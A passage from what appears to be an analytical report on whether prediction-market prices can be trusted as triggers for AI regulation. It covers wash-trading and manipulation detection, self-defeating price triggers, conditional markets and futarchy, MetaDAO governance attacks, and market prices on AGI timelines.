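Analysts can still link many wallets. Sirolly and colleagues looked for direct transfers of money between wallets and for similar display names. They found 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" that traded almost exclusively with one another and together traded more than 116 million shares and lost $57.86. Some other clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets. But these methods work best on people who make little effort to hide, because a manipulator can fund each wallet from a different source and give the wallets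 unrelated names.

### Sudden moves and reversals

Once the analyst has some idea of who is trading, they can check whether the price moved more than usual for the amount of net buying. This requires an estimate of Kyle's *λ*, the price change per dollar of net buying, from a quiet period in the same contract. If $8,000 of net buying normally raises the price by five cents but this time raised it by fifteen, *λ* has tripled.

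The change could have an innocent cause. Market makers often withdraw their offers before an important announcement, and any order then moves the price further. Ibrahim and Zaki treat price impact as a normal part of trading and do not infer intent from it, which is the right approach when only price data is available.

A reversal is better evidence. If a price rises because of new information, it should stay up on average, whereas a rise caused by uninformed buying should fade as other people trade against it. Analysts can measure this as

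reversal = (peak price − later price) / (peak price − starting price).

If a contract rises from 30 cents to 40 and then falls to 32, without any relevant news, it has lost 80% of its gain. This suggests that the 40-cent price was distorted, but not that anybody meant to distort it, because an impatient buyer who takes every offer in a thin order book will produce the same pattern.

The random bets on Manifold show how much a reversal test can miss. Rasooly and Rozzi knew that all their bets were uninformed, yet other traders reversed only a quarter of the average push in the first week, or about 1.25 points out of five. If the price of a typical contract moves randomly by two points a day, it moves about five points over a week, which is too much for anyone to pick out a reversal of 1.25 in one contract. Rasooly and Rozzi could average over hundreds of markets, and Dai and colleagues over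 thousands of settlements, but a contract on a serious AI accident might provide only one large move to study.

Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. After a month, a fall in the price could be a slow correction or a response to something that happened in the meantime.

### Comparing prices across contracts

An analyst can check for distortion without waiting by comparing the prices of the same contract on different exchanges at the same moment. If it costs 41 cents on Polymarket and 35 on Kalshi, at least one of the prices is probably wrong. A six-cent gap deserves attention if the gap between the two exchanges normally stays within a cent, but it means little if the gap often reaches five cents because of fees and the difficulty of moving money between exchanges.

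A price gap between two exchanges may reflect differences in contract wording rather than distortion. If one exchange counts a two-week delay to a training run as a "pause" while the other requires a public announcement, the contracts cover different events and should have different prices. A small gap doesn't prove that a price is fair either, since traders on one exchange may copy a distorted price from another, as they may have done in 2024.

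Related contracts on the same exchange provide another comparison. If exactly one of several AI companies can be first to reach some milestone, the prices of the "yes" contracts should add up to about $1. Polymarket doesn't link the order books of such contracts automatically, as Sirolly and colleagues explain, but traders quickly exploit any mismatch. Their trades can also spread a distortion to the other contracts. If someone pushes one company's price from 30 cents to 40, traders can profit by selling the whole set, which lowers the other companies' prices as well as the inflated one.

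The prices of contracts with different deadlines should be consistent. An AI pause before July 2027 is at least as likely as one before January 2027, so the contract with the later deadline should never be cheaper. News that a pause is imminent should raise both prices, while a trader who buys the January contract to push up its price initially raises only that one.

Pirrong used a more developed version of this idea to detect the soybean squeeze. A general shortage raises soybean prices in many places and for many delivery dates, while a squeeze mainly affects the price for one delivery month in one place.

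The test starts by estimating how the July price normally moves with prices for later months and other locations. In an invented example, a 1% rise in the later contracts usually goes with a 0.9% rise in the July contract, and predictions based on this pattern are typically off by 0.5 percentage points. If the later contracts rise by 1% on a day when July rises by 4%, 3.1 percentage points of the July rise are unexplained. That is about six times the usual error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

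A blocked canal near Chicago could raise the July price in the same way, so Pirrong also looked at timing and shipments. A squeeze should end when the large trader's position ends. It should also draw extra soybeans into Chicago that later have to be shipped out, even though doing so makes no commercial sense. Ferruzzi's July squeeze showed both signs.

Comparing a price with one predicted from other prices can understate a distortion. If a squeeze pulls soybeans out of central Illinois, prices there rise too, which raises the predicted price and hides part of the distortion. The comparison also depends on prices that the large trader can't easily influence. Soybeans have dozens of these, while a contract on whether one AI lab will pause its research may have none.

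### Volume and wash trading

Someone with two accounts can create trading volume by selling contracts from one to the other, a practice known as wash trading, which US law prohibits. High volume makes a price look trustworthy because it seems to show that many people have put money behind it.

Sirolly and colleagues describe a typical case from November 2024, in a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1.0% and 1.5%. Two of the "MAY" wallets passed the same 7,291 "no" contracts back and forth 90 times in about half an hour, until an outsider happened to take one of the orders. This created a volume of about 656,000 contracts with roughly $7,200 of capital.

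Cheap contracts make this even easier. At a tenth of a cent each, 100,000 contracts cost $100. Polymarket counted volume in contracts but displayed it with a dollar sign, so each trade of all 100,000 would have added "$100,000" to the total.

Older detection methods look for closed loops, in which contracts pass through several wallets and return to where they started. These methods miss many wash trades, because an outsider can interrupt the loop and traders can make the pattern more complicated. Sirolly and colleagues start from how often each wallet closes the positions it opens. Market makers also close positions often, so the method then looks at whom each wallet trades with. It repeatedly replaces each wallet's score with a weighted average of its initial score and its trading partners' scores, until the scores stop changing.

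Suppose a market maker and a wash trader both start with a score of 0.9, and each one's new score is the equally weighted average of its own score and its trading partners' average score. The market maker trades mostly with ordinary people who score 0.2, so its score falls to about 0.55. The wash trader trades with other wallets that score 0.9, so its score stays at 0.9. Trades between wallets with high enough scores count as likely wash trades.

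By this method, wash trading made up nearly 25% of all Polymarket's volume up to October 2025. The share reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose back to about 20% in early October.

| Type of market | Likely wash trading, share of all volume |
|---|---|
| Sports | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Politics | 12% |
| Cryptocurrency | 3% |

Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check these estimates against. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by the research firm Chaos Labs that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market. Chaos Labs used a different method and covered fewer contracts than the 17% estimate for elections, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that any single estimate could be quite inaccurate.

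Most of these wash traders probably didn't care about the price. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, and many users expected it to reward active accounts with a new digital token, so trading with oneself was a cheap way to qualify. Wash trading therefore shows that the market is less liquid than it appears, but not necessarily that someone has distorted its price.

Some wash trades move the last-traded price. In a contract on an American football award in December 2024, two wallets linked by money transfers traded "yes" with each other at 1.6 cents and again about a minute later at 5.6 cents, with no other trades in between. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell was probably wide, so the traders could choose almost any price inside it. A contract on an AI catastrophe might trade at similar prices, and the same jump would make the risk appear to have more than tripled.

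Open interest is harder to fake than volume. A trader who buys both "yes" and "no" contracts through separate wallets can inflate it, but each pair ties up $1 until the contract settles or the trader closes the position. Comparing volume with open interest is therefore a quick way to spot suspicious trading. The ratio of volume to open interest rose sharply on Polymarket in 2024 and 2025, although Sirolly and colleagues caution that legitimate automated trading may have contributed.

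### What a court has to decide

US exchanges have a legal duty to watch for all of this. They must monitor trading to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruption of settlement, according to the Federal Register notice. If an exchange or the CFTC wants to punish someone for manipulating a price, however, suspicious patterns aren't enough. Under the traditional US test, the CFTC must prove that

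- the trader had the ability to influence the price
- the trader intended to create an artificial price
- the price was in fact artificial
- the trader caused it to be artificial.

A trader's holdings and price impact are evidence that the trader could move the price, and comparisons like Pirrong's help show that the price was artificial and who caused it. Intent is usually the hardest to prove, because it requires emails, recorded calls or trades that make no sense unless the trader wanted to move the price.

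Collecting and arguing over that evidence takes years. In its final decision in 2008, the CFTC found that Anthony DiPlacido, an energy trader, had manipulated the settlement prices of electricity futures in 1998. The evidence included recorded phone calls, which helped to establish his intent, and trades he had made at worse prices than other people were offering.

The CFTC lost a similar case against the trading firm DRW. In 2011 DRW repeatedly placed bids while the daily settlement price of an interest-rate contract was being determined. The bids raised the price, which benefited DRW because it already owned some of the contracts. The CFTC sued in 2013. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the CFTC had not proved the price was artificial, because DRW had good reason to believe the contract was worth more than its previous price and was willing to trade at the prices it bid. It therefore took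 seven years to get an authoritative answer on whether DRW had distorted the price or corrected it.

A newer provision is easier to use because it covers fraud and doesn't require proof of an artificial price. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* describes two cases that relied on it, both over insider trading on a prediction platform. But insider trading tends to make a price more accurate, so winning such a case does little to show whether the price was distorted. A rich trader with a mistaken hunch can also distort a price without breaking any law.

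With a price trigger, a regulator has to judge whether the price is distorted much sooner than a court could. If a contract must stay above 35 cents for two weeks to force a hearing, the regulator has two weeks to decide. Even emergency action can take longer. Traders began to expect Ferruzzi's squeeze in late May 1989, and the exchange ordered the company to sell about seven weeks later.

### Why most alarms would be false

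A regulator could treat a price as suspect whenever a statistical test flags it, without having to prove that anyone manipulated it. But manipulation is probably rare, so most of the trading flagged by even a good test would be honest.

Suppose manipulators cause 2% of large price moves, and a test flags 80% of those moves along with 10% of all the others. Out of 1,000 large moves, manipulators cause 20, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Manipulators therefore caused only 16 of the 114 flagged moves, or 14%. To raise that share to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

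The same test is more useful for reassurance. Of the 886 moves it doesn't flag, manipulators caused four, or about 0.5%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that manipulators cause 2% of large moves. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be much higher for a contract whose price triggers a policy, because the trigger gives people a reason to manipulate the price. If manipulators caused 20% of large moves near the trigger level, about two-thirds of the moves the same test flagged would be manipulation.

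Two tests for manipulation would make closely related errors, because one kind of honest trader tends to set off several tests at once. Requiring both to flag a move would therefore screen out fewer false alarms than if their errors were unrelated. In that case, with a second test as accurate as the first, manipulators would account for 57% of the moves that both flagged, although the tests would together catch only 64% of manipulation.

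A large buyer with inside information can leave the same evidence as a manipulator. An AI lab employee who learns of an unannounced pause may buy a large share of the contracts, and may use several accounts to avoid attention. The price then jumps without any public news and moves away from the price on other exchanges. The market makers in Kyle's model can't tell an informed buyer from a manipulator either.

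The way someone trades is a partial clue to manipulation. A buyer who wants to profit has a reason to buy gradually and pay as little as possible, while a manipulator may want the price to jump. Deliberately paying too much was part of the evidence against DiPlacido. But an insider who expects news within an hour also has to buy quickly, and a patient manipulator can trade like a careful investor.

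The outcome is most useful for detecting a distorted price when a trader claims to know the outcome for certain. The "yes" contract on Bezos attending the Super Bowl fell from about 70 cents to 30, and he stayed away. Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that the sellers knew his plans or that manipulators had pushed the price down from a fair 70 cents. He was certain to stay away in the first case and had a 30% chance of doing so in the second, so his absence should raise the observer's probability that the sellers knew from 50% to 77%. When a trader has only a better estimate of the odds, as the French trader believed he did, a single outcome is much weaker evidence. Either way, the evidence arrives only when the contract settles, after a regulator relying on the price would have had to decide whether to act.

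## Does a price stay informative once policy depends on it?

A price trigger can make a contract's price useless to a regulator even if nobody tries to manipulate the contract and its price is always fair. The trigger changes how likely the event is, and traders allow for this when they decide what to pay.

### A trigger that no price can satisfy

A contract pays $1 if an AI system reaches some dangerous milestone by the end of next year. Traders agree that the chance of this is 70% if developers carry on as they are, and 20% if a regulator imposes a pause. The regulator has promised to impose a pause if the price reaches 60 cents.

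A pause takes effect if the price reaches 60 cents. The contract is worth 70 cents without a pause and 20 cents with one, so traders buy when the price is below 60 cents and sell when it is at or above 60. No price therefore equals the contract's expected payoff under the policy that price leads to.

A real exchange would still display a price, probably around 60 cents, while traders guessed whether the trigger would go off. That price makes sense if they put the chance of a pause at 20%, because 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. But the price could also be around 60 cents if the milestone had a 90% chance without a pause and a 40% chance with one, and traders put the chance of a pause at 60%. The regulator would learn only that the milestone has at least a 60% chance without a pause. Small random movements in the price would decide whether the pause happened.

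The regulator can avoid the contradiction by making a pause gradually more likely as the price rises. Suppose the chance of a pause is zero at 40 cents, rises evenly, and reaches 100% at 80 cents. At a price of *p* cents the chance is (*p* − 40)/40, and a pause takes 50 points off the chance of the milestone, so the price has to satisfy

*p* = 70 − 50 × (*p* − 40)/40.

The solution is a price of 53.3 cents, where the chance of a pause is one in three. The regulator can recover the 70% from this price. A one-in-three chance of losing 50 points lowers the price by 16.7 cents, and adding that to 53.3 gives 70.

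This recovery works only if the regulator already knows that a pause lowers the milestone's chance by 50 points, and if traders know the rule and believe it. If the regulator thought the reduction was 30 points, it would estimate the chance at 63%. If traders were sure the regulator would not pause, they would pay 70 cents, and the regulator's formula would give the milestone a 107.5% chance. The calculation also magnifies small errors. Under this rule, a one-point change in the underlying chance moves the price by only 0.44 cents, so a one-cent distortion in the price changes the regulator's estimate by 2.25 points.

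A regulator that has correctly worked out the 70% would still find it hard to use. It may well want to pause for certain, but traders who expected that would pay only 20 cents. To keep the price informative, the regulator has to decide by lottery whether to pause and accept a two-in-three chance of doing nothing, which would be very hard to defend if an accident followed.

### Why the regulator still needs its own information

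Central banks face the same problem with forecasts. Suppose a bank wants 2% inflation and changes interest rates whenever private forecasters predict anything else. If this worked perfectly, forecasters would always predict 2%, and their forecasts would no longer help the bank choose the right interest rate. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) showed that strict rules of this kind typically have no equilibrium, and that more general forecast-based rules are prone to having several. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank still needs an explicit model of the economy. The regulator in the pause example also needs a model to arrive at the 50 points.

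*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies people who intervene after seeing a share price, such as bank supervisors and company directors. In an invented example, one bank's shares are worth $4 without the supervisor's help and $6 with it. Another bank's shares are worth $6 without any help. If traders expect the supervisor to help the weak bank, both banks' shares trade at $6, and the supervisor can't tell from the price which one needs help.

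A supervisor with some information of its own can tell a $4 bank from a $6 one. If it can estimate a bank's unaided value to within a dollar through inspections, it won't confuse the two, and it can then use the price to refine its estimate. Goldstein, Bond and Prescott concluded in an earlier version of the paper that proposals to supervise banks by market prices work only when the gap between the market's information and the regulator's isn't too large.

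A price trigger could only partly make up for inadequate AI safety tests, because a low price on an accident contract could mean either that the models are safe or that traders expect an intervention. The regulator would need decent tests to tell which.

A trigger can also reduce how much information reaches the market. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, showed that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know when a government learns of a problem from the price and corrects it. Under the gradual rule above, suppose traders at first put the chance of the milestone at 40%, and a researcher discovers that it is 70%. Without a trigger, the researcher could pay 40 cents for a contract worth 70. With the trigger, the contract is worth only about 53 cents once the news is in the price, so the profit falls from 30 cents to 13,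 and some people will no longer find the research worth doing.

### When the action pushes the price further

A pause lowers the price that triggered it, but other actions can raise the price that triggered them. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company delays its next model. The chance of a delay is 30% without a government inspection and 80% with one, and the government inspects only if the price reaches 60 cents. Two prices are consistent with this rule. At 30 cents the government doesn't inspect, so the contract is worth 30 cents, and at 80 cents it does, so the contract is worth 80 cents. The facts about the company and its model don't determine which price the market settles on.

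Economists have studied this mostly in contingent convertible bonds. A bank sells these as debt, but they convert into shares if the bank gets into trouble, so it owes less when it would struggle to raise money. One proposal was to convert them when the bank's share price falls to a set level.

A hypothetical bank has 100 million shares and $300 million of these bonds, which convert if the share price falls to $8. "Value of the bank" here means what is left for shareholders and these bondholders after all other debts are paid.

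| New shares bondholders receive | Value of the bank | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Which price fits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1,200 million | $9.00 | $6.00 | Both |
| 20 million | $1,080 million | $7.80 | $9.00 | Neither |
| 37.5 million | $1,200 million | $9.00 | $8.73 | $9.00 only |

In the top row, conversion favors bondholders so much that it pushes the share price far below the trigger, and the fear of conversion proves correct. In the middle row, it favors existing shareholders so much that it lifts the price back above the trigger, much as a pause can push a price back below its trigger. In the bottom row, 37.5 million shares at the $8 trigger price are worth exactly the $300 million that the bank owed, so nobody gains or loses from conversion at that price.

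Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that only designs of the kind in the bottom row have a single equilibrium. This restriction prevents the bonds from penalising managers who take excessive risks. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) then found an error in the theorem behind this claim. They built a model within the same framework in which the share price can have a single equilibrium even when conversion penalises shareholders. But their correction concerns actions that push the price further past the trigger, so it offers little reassurance about a pause that sends the price back.

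Where two prices are possible, somebody who knows nothing about the event can profit by moving the market from one to the other. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes how this works with company shares. A speculator sells the shares of a company that is considering an investment. The directors take the falling price as bad news about the investment and cancel it. If the investment was good, the company is now worth less, and the speculator can buy the shares back for less than they sold for. Buying shares to push the price up doesn't profit the trader in the same way, because tricking the directors into a bad investment leaves the trader owning part of a company that has wasted its money.

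In the inspection example, with the scoring rule from earlier in the report and *b* = $10,000, a trader who pushes the delay contract from 30 cents to 60 spends $5,596 on 12,528 contracts. That price triggers the inspection, which makes the contracts worth 80 cents each, so the trader expects to make about $4,430 even without any outside stake. Counter-traders can stop this only by selling before the price reaches 60 cents. Once the inspection is certain, 80 cents is the fair price, and selling below it loses money on average. The same tactic fails in the pause example, because the pause leaves the buyer holding contracts worth 20 cents each.

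### What happened in the laboratory

Models with no equilibrium, or with two, don't predict what people will do when they have to trade anyway. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2014), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market‐Price Triggers*, therefore ran laboratory markets to compare three ways of deciding when to convert a bank's bonds. In the first, a fixed price triggered conversion. In the second, participants playing regulators saw the market price and decided whether to convert. In the third, the regulators also saw a prediction market on whether conversion would happen. The early sessions, in 2010 and 2011, involved 424 undergraduate volunteers at Virginia Commonwealth University, according to the Richmond Fed.

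The fixed trigger and the regulators both led to conversion errors, as theory predicted, and the market also allocated the asset inefficiently. Adding the prediction market helped somewhat, probably because it gave a separate estimate of the chance of conversion, which the share price combines with the asset's underlying value. A regulator who sees a share price of $6 and a 90% chance of conversion knows that the price already includes the effect of converting.

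Davis and Prescott (2017) then asked when a regulator does better than a fixed trigger. If conversion lowered the value of existing shares, regulators made fewer errors, particularly when they had their own information or incentives that biased them against converting. If conversion raised the value of existing shares, the fixed trigger made fewer errors when regulators had such information or incentives, and also when they could delay. A pause resembles the second case because it moves the price back across the trigger. This suggests that human judgement may not fix a self-defeating rule, though the regulators in the experiment were students who played the role for an hour with far less information than a real agency would have.

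### Conditional markets

The price in the pause example reflects both how likely the milestone is without a pause and how likely a pause is. Conditional markets separate the two. Trades in a conditional market stand only if a stated decision is taken, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. One market would cover the milestone if there is a pause, and another if there isn't. In the simplest case, they would trade at 20 and 70 cents however likely a pause was. The difference would give the regulator the pause's 50-point effect, which it previously had to know in advance.

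In a 1999 article, Hanson proposed using such markets to advise on decisions. He called the idea futarchy when applied to government. The government would adopt a policy if traders expected better results on the voters' chosen goals with it than without it. Similarly, a company's board could compare the expected share price if it dismisses the chief executive with the expected price if it doesn't.

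A practical drawback is that traders tie up money in bets that may be cancelled. If a pause has a 5% chance of happening, a trader who spots a mistake in the pause market has a 95% chance of getting only a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the exchange, points out that a savings account paying 4% can easily be a better use of the money. Metaculus has tried conditional questions without money at stake, but Asterisk reports that the people who might have used the answers didn't adopt them.

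### Trading to change the decision

Refunds also let a trader mislead the decision-maker without losing money. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) showed that when the decision-maker always picks the option with the best price, a trader can earn more by reporting falsely.

Suppose a developer has two safety plans for a new model and will adopt the one with the higher price in a conditional market on whether a serious accident is avoided. Plan A trades at 75 cents and plan B at 30. A trader knows that the true chances of avoiding an accident are 80% under plan A and 60% under plan B. The scoring rule again has *b* = $10,000.

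| What the trader does | Plan adopted | Trades refunded | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves A to 80 cents and B to 60 | A | Those on B | $70 |
| Moves A to 59 cents and B to 60 | B | Those on A | $1,920 |

The trader could earn little on plan A because the market had priced it almost correctly. The price of plan B was badly wrong, but the trader can profit from that error only if the developer adopts B. Pushing A down to 59 cents costs the trader nothing, because the developer's choice of B cancels all trades on A. The developer then faces a 40% chance of an accident instead of 20%. A later trader who knew the true risks could push A back up, so this manipulation works best just before the decision.

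*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to remove traders' incentive to distort prices to change the decision. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the market must scale up gains and losses on an option in inverse proportion to that chance. If the developer adopts the lower-priced plan 5% of the time, the market multiplies gains and losses on that plan's contracts by 20. The average profit from correcting either plan's price then doesn't depend on which plan is ahead, so a trader gains nothing by changing the decision.

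To keep traders honest, the developer has to adopt the worse plan one time in 20. A lower probability would make this rarer but increase the multiplier. A trader who would normally risk $1,000 must be able to cover $20,000 at 5%, and $100,000 at 1%. This may be acceptable for a choice between two web page designs, but a regulator deciding whether to pause a dangerous training run would occasionally have to let the run continue so that traders stay honest.

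### What a decision reveals

Conditional prices can mislead even when every trader is honest, because a decision often reveals something about the world. Suppose a regulator has confidential test results that are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. A pause would halve the chance of an accident either way, from 40% to 20% if the results are alarming and from 4% to 2% if they are reassuring.

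If the regulator pauses only when the results are alarming, the contract on an accident after a pause trades at 20 cents, and the contract on an accident without one trades at 4. Both prices are correct as bets, since accidents will be five times as common after pauses. But anyone who used them to decide whether to pause would wrongly conclude that pauses cause accidents.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, made this point with an example of an election in which the chance of a nuclear attack is two in seven whoever takes office, yet the conditional prices for the two candidates differ. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) and also claimed that the problem remains even if the market determines the decision.

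In Dynomight's example, traders buy contracts that pay out if a coin lands heads. Coin A is known to land heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. The coin with the higher-priced contract gets flipped, and contracts on the other are cancelled and refunded. A trader should pay more for B's contract, although B is slightly less likely to land heads. Buyers get paid if B is always heads, but if someone discovers before the close that it is always tails, its price falls below A's and they get their money back.

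Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold. Coin B's type was to be revealed 24 hours before the close. B's price soon rose to about 90%, and another user added further markets to try to correct the gap, but it remained. The final decision would still have been a good one, because by the close everyone knew which coin was better, but someone who relied on the prices before the reveal would have been badly misled.

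Dynomight then described a version in which the decision itself can go wrong. Each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that coin B's type becomes public. If the market closes first, B is flipped with its type still unknown, but if the type comes out first, B is flipped only if it always lands heads. B is flipped in 79.5% of all cases and lands heads in 59% of all cases, so a contract on it is worth 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents. Even if B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, its contract would be worth 62 cents, still more than A's. A sudden close would then lead to flipping B, even though it would be 15 points less likely than A to land heads.

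Changing the payouts doesn't solve this. Dynomight proved that if bets are cancelled whenever the final price falls below some level, no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe. Suppose two traders agree about everything that could happen if the bets stand, but disagree about what would happen if they are cancelled. They expect the same winnings from any formula, so they will pay the same price even though they have different beliefs about the option. The proof doesn't apply to the scheme with the 5% chance, because no price makes cancellation certain under that scheme.

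In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in both coin markets are far from 59 cents and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. But he attributed the bias to a particular order of events, in which traders set the price, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. He had written about this since 1999, and he advised avoiding that order. He argued that people with access to the decision-maker's information should be free to trade, and that the decision-maker should announce the time of the decision just before it comes. If the timing is uncertain, he recommended a fresh market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

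Hanson's other suggestion, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the markets would otherwise have accepted. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He acknowledges that random rejection fixes only the estimate of what happens without the change. For AI, the harm depends on which option counts as the change. If a developer needs permission for each large training run, a random rejection delays a run that was probably safe. If training is allowed by default and a pause is the change, a random rejection lets a run continue when traders thought it should stop.

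They disagree mostly about how often the bad order of events occurs. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare, and shows that only an unlucky combination of circumstances reverses the ranking of two options. A reader of Dynomight's post made a related defence with a medical example. Traders might overprice leg amputation as a cancer treatment while it looks unlikely to be chosen, because they expect a refund unless scans support it. Once it is about to be chosen without scans, holders will hurry to sell. That is a good reply when no information can arrive before the decision, but in the version with the sudden close, traders get no warning.

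AI regulation seems likely to produce the bad order often. A regulator receives confidential test results, can act at any time, and will probably act soon after alarming news. Letting its staff trade would conflict with rules against betting on inside information, including those of the existing AI-pause contract. Publishing all the test results before each decision would work better, but some of them could help people misuse the models. In these conditions, decision-makers should treat conditional prices as Dynomight recommends, as one piece of evidence, to be read about as sceptically as a correlation in survey data.

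### MetaDAO's markets

The most extensive real test of futarchy comes from cryptocurrency. MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023, governs itself through conditional markets and provides them to other projects. Anyone can propose an action, such as spending part of a project's treasury. Traders then buy and sell the project's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market for several days. If the average price is higher in the pass market, the proposal takes effect and the trades in the fail market are cancelled. Otherwise, the proposal fails and the trades in the pass market are cancelled.

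At least two people have tried to sway a decision by trading in the market that determined it. In an early case, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. According to the founder's account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Hawkins spent $250,000 pushing up the pass price, at times bidding twice what the tokens were worth. Other traders kept selling to him, and the proposal failed. The episode shows that those traders were alert. But Hawkins committed far more than the discount could have earned him, so it doesn't show what a manipulator with a sensible plan could do.

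The attack on Umbra, a privacy project, was more serious. On July 31, 2026, someone proposed sending its whole treasury of $1.57 million to their own wallet. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* reconstructed the trading. The attacker raised the pass price with many small purchases, then sold $103,600 of tokens in the fail market, driving the price there down to 26 cents. Later someone sold $86,000 in the pass market, and 67 more trades followed within eight minutes. The pass price fell back below the fail price and ended 17% lower, so the proposal failed. The attacker had used about $135,000.

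A few weeks earlier, an attacker had succeeded against BonkDAO, where token holders vote on proposals. The attacker bought about $4.4 million of tokens, enough to meet the 1% turnout requirement, and approved a transfer to themselves while hardly anyone else voted. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) put the loss at about $20 million. Blockworks Research argues that BonkDAO's voters had little reason to take part, whereas Umbra's attacker created cheap tokens in the fail market that anyone could buy for a profit. The comparison favours markets, but it involves only one attack on each system.

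Umbra's traders also had an unusually easy question to judge. Anyone could see that a token would be worth less after its project had given away all its money, so they could trade against the attacker without worrying that the attacker knew something they didn't. The token holders also stood to lose the treasury. Honest traders disagree about the effects of an AI pause, and most of the people an accident would harm hold no contracts. In Umbra's case, the prize was more than ten times what the attacker spent. Total trading came to about $358,000, so it is unclear whether Umbra's traders could have stopped someone willing to spend $1 million.

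Other MetaDAO decisions are harder to judge. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported that in October 2025 its traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at 30–40% below the market price, which looks sensible. In March 2026 a market forced the project Ranger Finance to return $5.04 million to its token holders, after some of them accused it of misstating its revenue. According to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets*, supporters saw this as protection for investors, while critics thought uninformed traders had shut down a business. Nobody can check who was right, because we can't observe what the tokens would have been worth if the proposal to return the money had failed.

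A buyout in June 2026 raises a different doubt. Holders of about 65% of the circulating tokens of a project called ZKFG proposed to take it private and let everyone else redeem their tokens for 15 cents each. The proposal passed, with the pass price at 16.14 cents and the fail price at 15.45, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026). Solana Compass interprets the gap as the value the market placed on the deal. But it is odd to pay 16.14 cents for a token that will be redeemable for 15. If the pass price had been 15 cents, it would have been below the fail price and the proposal would have failed. Traders may have doubted that the buyers would come up with the money, or expected them to make a better offer later. The group's large holding may instead have kept the pass price up. We can't tell from the prices alone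 which explanation is right.

MetaDAO doesn't rely on prices alone either. A small group holds keys that can remove or cancel proposals, although the organisation plans to give up such powers eventually. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that systems like this need human reviewers, because a proposer can find ways to raise the pass price above the fail price without making the tokens more valuable. Hanson, who advises MetaDAO in return for 0.1% of its tokens, helped design how it averages prices.

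MetaDAO's markets also have the advantage of paying traders sooner than markets on AI policy would. A trader who buys in the winning MetaDAO market owns an ordinary token a few days later and can sell it immediately. A trader who thinks a pause would prevent an accident in 2030 has to wait until 2030 to be paid, and gets only a refund if the pause never happens.

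## What do market prices say about AI timelines, and can they be trusted?

The best-known bets on AI timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. There is no agreed test for AGI, so Kalshi and Polymarket settle their main AGI contracts on whether a company says it has built AGI. On Manifold, traders bet play money on whether AGI will exist by a given year. The forecasting site Metaculus combines people's predictions of when AGI will arrive, without any betting.

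### Prices and volumes

The 2026 prices in the table come from the pages *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that displays Kalshi's contracts. The Information reported the figures from late 2025.

| Question | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: any company announces AGI before 2029 / 2030 / 2031 | June 2026 | 64% / 71% / 73% |
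| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 / 2028 / 2030 | April 2026 | 15% / 26% / 44% |
| Kalshi and Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | Late 2025 | 11–15% |
| Manifold: AGI before 2036 | Late 2025 | About 50% |
| Manifold: AGI before 2028 | Early 2025 | 47% |
| Metaculus: a general AI system that also has robotic skills | Early 2025 | 50% by mid-2030 |

AI improved a great deal after June 2026, so even the newest of these prices may be out of date.

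The two Manifold figures differ by about eight years, either because traders changed their minds during 2025 or because the questions defined AGI differently. Different definitions are quite possible, since any Manifold user can write a question. Metaculus forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their individual forecasts running from December 2026 to March 2039.

Few people trade the AGI contracts. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* reports that by June 2026, 504 traders had traded about $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of the year, and that the contract had $9,139 in liquidity. Ibrahim and Zaki put the median cost of raising a technology contract's price by five points at $8,144, which suggests that one person with modest savings could have moved the OpenAI contract's price.

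Shorter-term bets on AI companies attract far more money. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had drawn $1.82 million by mid-June, and bets on a single OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in late 2025. Asterisk counted $25 million in bets on which labs would have the top models on certain dates. These sums are tiny beside the roughly $142 billion that people traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker (2026), *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*.

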